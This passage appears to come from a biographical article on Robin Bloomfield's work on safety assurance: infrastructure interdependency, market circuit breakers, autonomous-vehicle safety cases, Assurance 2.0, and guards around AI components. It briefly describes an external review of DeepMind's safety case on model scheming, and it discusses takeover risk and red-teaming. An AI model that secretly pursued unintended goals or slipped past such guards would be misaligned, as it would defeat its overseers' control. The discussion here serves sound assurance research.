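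This answer is strong when the doubt is about the program, but much weaker when the doubt is about the argument. If the expert's 5% reflects a worry that the simulated emergencies are unlike real ones, a thousand successes on the simulator do little to remove it, and the original formula still applies to that part of the doubt. The initial 95% also needs a basis, which is usually expert judgement about the design and the people who built it.

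### Dependencies between infrastructures

Bloomfield also questioned assumptions of independence in larger systems. In the earlier example, a power cut disables the telephones that its repair crews need. If the telephone exchange has batteries for eight hours and the crews usually restore power within six, most cuts end before the telephones fail, and only the rare long cuts are prolonged. Someone who studied either network on its own would therefore underestimate the number of very long failures.

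Bloomfield developed preliminary interdependency analysis with Peter Popov, Kizito Salako, Vladimir Stankovic and Wright, and the group published the method in full in 2017. Analysts begin with a rough model of which services depend on which, and add detail only where the people responsible for the infrastructure need it. They can then use a software tool to explore "what if" questions, such as how far an accident or an intrusion would spread. The simple models help explain the risk to people who do not need the engineering details. The detailed models combine random failures with the physical behaviour of the network.

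According to City, University of London, the work informed Adelard's projects with the National Cyber Security Centre and, "to some extent", the Royal Academy of Engineering's 2018 report on cyber safety, which Bloomfield reviewed.

### Computer trading and Parliament

Bloomfield studied a very different kind of connected system, financial markets, for the government's Foresight project on computer trading. He wrote the study with Anne Wetherilt of the Bank of England, who contributed in a personal capacity. They compared a market crash to a serious nuclear accident because both do damage well beyond where they begin.

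Both industries halt operations when a measurement crosses a limit. Reactors have trip systems, and exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when, for example, prices move too far. But nuclear engineers set their limits by systematically analysing what can go wrong, and they state how reliable the protection must be and how often it may shut the plant down needlessly, perhaps once in ten years. The study found no formal way of stating how much anyone had to trust a market's controls. Finance also had no numerical targets for tolerable risk, and no equivalent of the British rule that operators must reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable.

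The study posed 14 questions: four on systemic risk, six on protection systems and four on the assurance of computers. One was whether regulators could define the set of adverse events that a market should be able to withstand, as nuclear designers do for a plant. Another was how reliable a market's protection system would need to be. A third was how much the trust needed differs between a single trading algorithm, the collective behaviour of many, and events that cross several markets. The authors imagined a market that could tolerate one rogue algorithm and had separate protection against dangerous collective behaviour. They could not recommend it, because the terms of the Foresight project ruled out policy recommendations.

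They acknowledged limits to the comparison. Engineers can measure the state of a reactor, but experts disagree about whether markets show recognisable signs before a crash. Reactor operators change procedures over months and equipment over years, whereas trading algorithms change quickly and traders may adapt to the protection or find ways to exploit it. This last difference is the most serious for anyone trying to quantify the risk. The tests of the trip system and the 1996 bound are both valid only if future demands resemble past ones, and market participants have good reason to change those demands. It still makes sense to ask how reliable a circuit breaker must be, but the answer may soon be out of date.

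According to the Centre for Software Reliability, Bloomfield also used the analysis of financial systems in a 2013 keynote to safety engineers, "Complex System Safety: swans, bugs, toads, dragons and other myths".

The Centre for Software Reliability partly credits the trading study with Wetherilt for Bloomfield's invitation to give evidence to Parliament's Commission on Banking Standards. Parliament had set up the commission in July 2012, after banks were found to have manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, according to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*. The commission's panel on wholesale markets began its public hearings that November with three academics, among them the computer scientist Dave Cliff, according to UK Parliament's *Commission announces Panel on the operation of wholesale markets* (2012). Bloomfield was not on the list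 for that session, and his staff profile dates his invitation to 2013. Neither the profile nor the Centre's account records whether he appeared before the commission or what he told it.

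## Assuring autonomous vehicles and AI

### From expert systems to self-driving cars

Bloomfield was writing about AI by 1988, the year after he left the CEGB. He and W. D. Ehrenberger contributed "Validation and licensing of intelligent software" to an International Atomic Energy Agency volume on how people and machines interact in nuclear plants. The best-known AI of that decade was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from a collection of rules. In their 2024 report on AI, Bloomfield and Rushby recall that expert systems were hard to trust because each rule could be reasonable while the whole collection contradicted itself or failed to cover some cases. An assessor could at least read those rules, whereas reading the millions or billions of numerical weights in a trained neural network reveals very little.

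In 2019 Bloomfield returned to the subject in "Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance", an article in the magazine *IEEE Computer* written with Heidy Khlaaf, Philippa Ryan Conmy and Gareth Fletcher of Adelard. Bloomfield and Rushby later cited it on how much credit a safety case should give to a learned component. If a car's safety case gives full credit to the neural network that spots pedestrians, the car is safe only if the network works. If it gives none, other parts of the car must prevent an accident when the network fails.

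Adelard and City studied road vehicles in the TIGARS project with Nagoya and Kanagawa universities and the Japanese company WITZ. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield and Khlaaf (2020) say the project aimed to work out how existing assurance methods must change for autonomous vehicles. The first volume of the project's notes covers safety requirements, resilience, systems whose surroundings keep changing, and the mathematical verification of machine learning. The second, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), covers simulation and testing, deliberate attack, existing standards, and defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause an accident.

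Bloomfield and Khlaaf argue that CAE would let engineers explore new ways of assuring a disruptive technology more quickly. The notes were guidance for people who develop and evaluate autonomous vehicles. In 2021 Bloomfield, Khlaaf and three colleagues followed them with *Safety case templates for autonomous systems*.

Intel also funded research on this problem. In October 2019 Bloomfield, Strigini, Peter Popov and Artur Garcez of City joined Intel's research institute on safe automated vehicles, alongside four other European universities. According to the Centre for Software Reliability, membership brought City US$278,000 for work on "Justifying the safety of autonomous vehicle systems".

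### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020. It keeps CAE and its five blocks but has much stricter requirements for each step in the argument. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, a paper for a UK AI Safety Institute conference, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that a step should normally be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true too.

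Suppose engineers claim that a driverless shuttle will never collide with a pedestrian because it detects everyone in its path and then brakes in time. Both supporting claims could be true and the main claim still false, because someone might walk into the side of the shuttle. The engineers must either narrow the main claim or add another supporting one. In an ordinary safety case, a reader might accept the original argument because it sounds sensible.

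Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that no case for such a car can be deductive, because nobody can fully predict what happens on a public road. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the steps can still be deductive even if engineers' knowledge of some facts is incomplete. The engineers must then state what they do not know, and either monitor it while the car is in use or accept it as a remaining risk. This answers the logical objection well, but engineers still face the difficulty of showing that the claims in the case are true. A deductive argument can be valid even if it includes a false claim such as "we have identified every serious hazard".

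Defeaters are meant to expose such weaknesses. Anyone who doubts part of a case records the doubt as a separate claim, such as "the shuttle does not recognise a person pushing a bicycle". The engineers must refute it with an argument and evidence, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the engineers answered it. The case is finished only when no credible new information would change the decision, a standard Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility.

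They also require engineers to weigh evidence against the opposite claim. One measure they use, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)],

where *P*(*E* | *C*) is the chance of seeing evidence *E* if claim *C* is true. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a pedestrian detector works at dusk or that it does not, and it then passes a trial that a working detector would pass 99% of the time. If a faulty one would pass 90% of the time, their confidence should rise only from 50% to 52%. If a faulty one would pass just 5% of the time, it should rise to 95%. The trial result is the same in both cases, but only the second trial could easily have exposed a fault. Someone still has to estimate how often a faulty detector would pass, which can be as hard as judging the detector itself.

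The US defence research agency DARPA paid for software to help with this work. Under its programme on automating certification, Bloomfield, Rushby and others developed the Clarissa tools on top of Adelard's ASCE. One tool assembles a case from a top-level claim, a description of the system, the evidence, and a library of standard arguments that Bloomfield and Rushby call theories. It can also identify evidence that the argument does not use. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some of the tools are still immature.

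### Guards for components that nobody fully understands

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. A neural network that mistakes a shadow for a person does little harm in a photo album, but the same mistake could make a car brake hard on a motorway. They point out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft.

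Bloomfield and Rushby's case against relying on tests starts from Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb that *n* hours without a failure, on their own, give only an even chance of another *n* hours without one. If engineers have examined a program's design and are already 95% confident that it has no faults, the same test supports a prediction of about 10*n* further hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers cannot have this prior confidence in machine learning, because nobody understands a trained network well enough to say why it should be free of faults.

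Self-driving cars require a great deal of confidence in their safety. There are slightly more than 10 deaths per billion miles driven on American roads, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a thousandfold improvement would mean about one death in 3.3 billion hours of driving, which is stricter than the usual target for catastrophic failures in aviation.

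Their answer is to put a guard around the learned component. For example, an AI system might fly a drone while a conventional navigation system checks that it stays inside a permitted area and takes over if it strays. The engineers do not have to understand the AI, because the drone is safe as long as the navigation system and the override work. They can sometimes change the job to make a guard possible, as when a driverless shuttle runs on a fenced track and does not need to recognise cyclists.

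A guard for a car on an ordinary road needs information about the car's surroundings. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and so never worked out where she was going. A guard that relied on the same perception would have made the same errors. Uber's method of combining its sensors was unusually poor, and engineers now have better ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to assure those either.

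A simple emergency brake is easier to assure but handles only some accidents. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A second AI system, trained on different data, would detect more. But some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so engineers cannot assume that the two AI systems would fail independently, just as they could not assume this of two versions of a reactor program.

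Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layers, with varied AI perception to keep the car out of danger and a conventional guard to intervene at the last second. Ideally the car would also recognise which of several narrowly defined driving situations it was in and use a guard designed for that situation. This is sensible engineering, but it does not reach the level of confidence they say the public may demand. They claim only moderate assurance for the layers that depend on AI.

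### Models with no fixed use

Guards are even harder to design for a large language model, because people may use the same model to write software and to ask about a rash. Engineers normally begin by listing the hazards of a particular use. In their conference paper, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this is difficult when nobody knows how a model will be used, and suggest studying a range of representative uses instead.

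They also concede that a general rule is hard to enforce, since a guard against plagiarism may be unable to distinguish a student copying an essay from someone who wants help with their English. In their 2024 report, they conclude that such general constraints cannot provide assurance. Some outputs are easier to check, whatever produced them. A conventional tool can verify a formal proof or simulate a proposed design. For everything else, they want developers to provide connections that let the people building a particular product add their own checks.

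Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from Koopman to argue that correcting a model's faults as they appear may not make serious failures rare. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first have seen practically all of its faults and can repair them. The developers of the second have seen about 1%, so repairing those leaves it nearly as dangerous as before. Bloomfield and Rushby think language models resemble the second system. However, the example assumes that each repair removes a single fault. If better training removes thousands of related faults at once, the prospects are better, though the developers would still need evidence that it had done so.

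The argument for guards also depends on how little researchers can learn by inspecting a model's internals. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that researchers have begun to link a network's learned concepts to clusters of its artificial neurons, but they consider this still some way from the understanding that assurance requires. Their advice to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes may still be too simple, because partial knowledge of a model's internals could provide an extra layer of checking, even if it could not support high confidence by itself.

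A different approach is to argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a certain kind of harm. Google DeepMind published a safety case of this type about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Bloomfield and six co-authors examined it using Assurance 2.0. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports substantive new concerns that affect the case's scope and how far decision-makers should rely on it.

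The review is good evidence that outsiders can find important problems that a developer has missed. It is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0 in particular, because one of the reviewers had helped to invent it and another method might have found the same problems. The review is also slightly at odds with Bloomfield's position, because DeepMind's case is about a model, and six months earlier he and Rushby had urged engineers to stop trying to align models and to concentrate on using them safely. An argument from inability does avoid the need to know a model's goals, but it may no longer hold as soon as a more capable model replaces the old one.

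### "Fairly good" AI and existential risk

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "artificial fairly general (or fairly good) intelligence" (AFGI) for systems that are cheap and competent enough to replace people, though not as good as the best of them. They expect such systems to put people out of work, fill the web with mediocre or false information, and weaken trust in institutions, even without malicious users or spectacular failures. Because the harm may build up slowly, they want governments to watch for it and help society adapt, for example by training people to work with AI.

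Bloomfield and Rushby are much less worried about AI that takes over or destroys humanity. In their October 2025 position paper, they call regulators' attention to this danger a distraction "amounting to regulatory capture". They argue that current technology is far from real intelligence, and that humans dominate the planet because they cooperate. In their 2024 report, they add that people could act together to outwit a machine that lacked the human ability to form shared goals.

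These are their weakest arguments. The forecast about intelligence was already doubtful when they made it, and AI has advanced quickly since. They accept that computers can communicate and act collectively, but regard this as programmed behaviour, unlike human teamwork. A coordinated attack would do its victims much the same harm either way. They also admit that societies have sometimes failed to unite against a danger they thought they could control, citing Germany in 1933.

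Bloomfield and Rushby think the danger is remote, but their criticism of how companies deal with extreme risks holds even if they are wrong about that. For a truly existential danger, they suggest a failure rate of around one in a trillion. Developers mostly rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. By comparison, assuring the most critical aircraft software typically costs more than developing it. If a company believes that its product could kill everyone, a few weeks of adversarial testing is out of proportion to the risk.

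### Using AI to write the case

Bloomfield has also tried using AI to do part of his own job. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) reported a trial with 285 claims from real safety cases. Gemini Pro, a Google model, turned each claim into a simple logical statement with a subject, a verb and an object, then turned the statement back into English. Bloomfield compared the results with the originals and found the following.

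| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning changed or lost | 36 | 13% |

The model translated simple sentences well but tended to drop qualifications. For example, it reduced "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". The check could also miss mistakes. "Threat assessment by system architecture" has no verb, so the model had to add one. If it wrongly added "is adequate" instead of "is performed", the translation back into English would repeat the error. More than 36 translations may therefore have been faulty.

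Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in the report of an engineering project called Hardens. He compared their lists using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. If two independent searches find mostly the same problems, few probably remain. The method gave an estimate of about 70 defeaters in all, but Bloomfield called the figure "not meaningful", partly because the two models may have learned from similar data. If they tend to notice the same problems, the method will underestimate how many both have missed. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, though they did find its general category.

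Both experiments date from March 2025, and the models are now old. The 13% error rate comes from one model working with one style of logic, so it is weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026. Bloomfield's other concern does not depend on the model. Engineers learn how a system can fail partly by struggling to write its safety case. If AI produces a flawless document and nobody has done that thinking, the people who approve the system may understand it less well than before.

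### Advice to the nuclear regulator

The nuclear industry, where Bloomfield began his career, now faces the same question. In April 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* as research report ONR-RRR-133, which it had commissioned from Adelard, Bloomfield's old firm. The report covers possible uses of AI, from predicting when equipment needs maintenance to writing safety cases. Stroud listed it as new guidance on AI in his talk that May.

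Adelard's advice is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's. Adelard advises engineers to analyse the whole "AI-modulated system", including the people who supervise it, before they examine the AI component. It also assumes for most purposes that a model stops learning before deployment, because showing that every later change would be safe is probably infeasible. A companion document from ONR (2026) sets out a route map for regulation and relates the risk of using a system to how independently it acts and how serious its failures would be.

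It is not known whether Bloomfield worked on the report. The public version names Adelard but no individual authors, and its drafts date from April 2025 to March 2026, well after the last dated record of him in an active post at the firm. The similarity of the advice to his own is weak evidence that he contributed, since Adelard's engineers had worked with his methods for decades.
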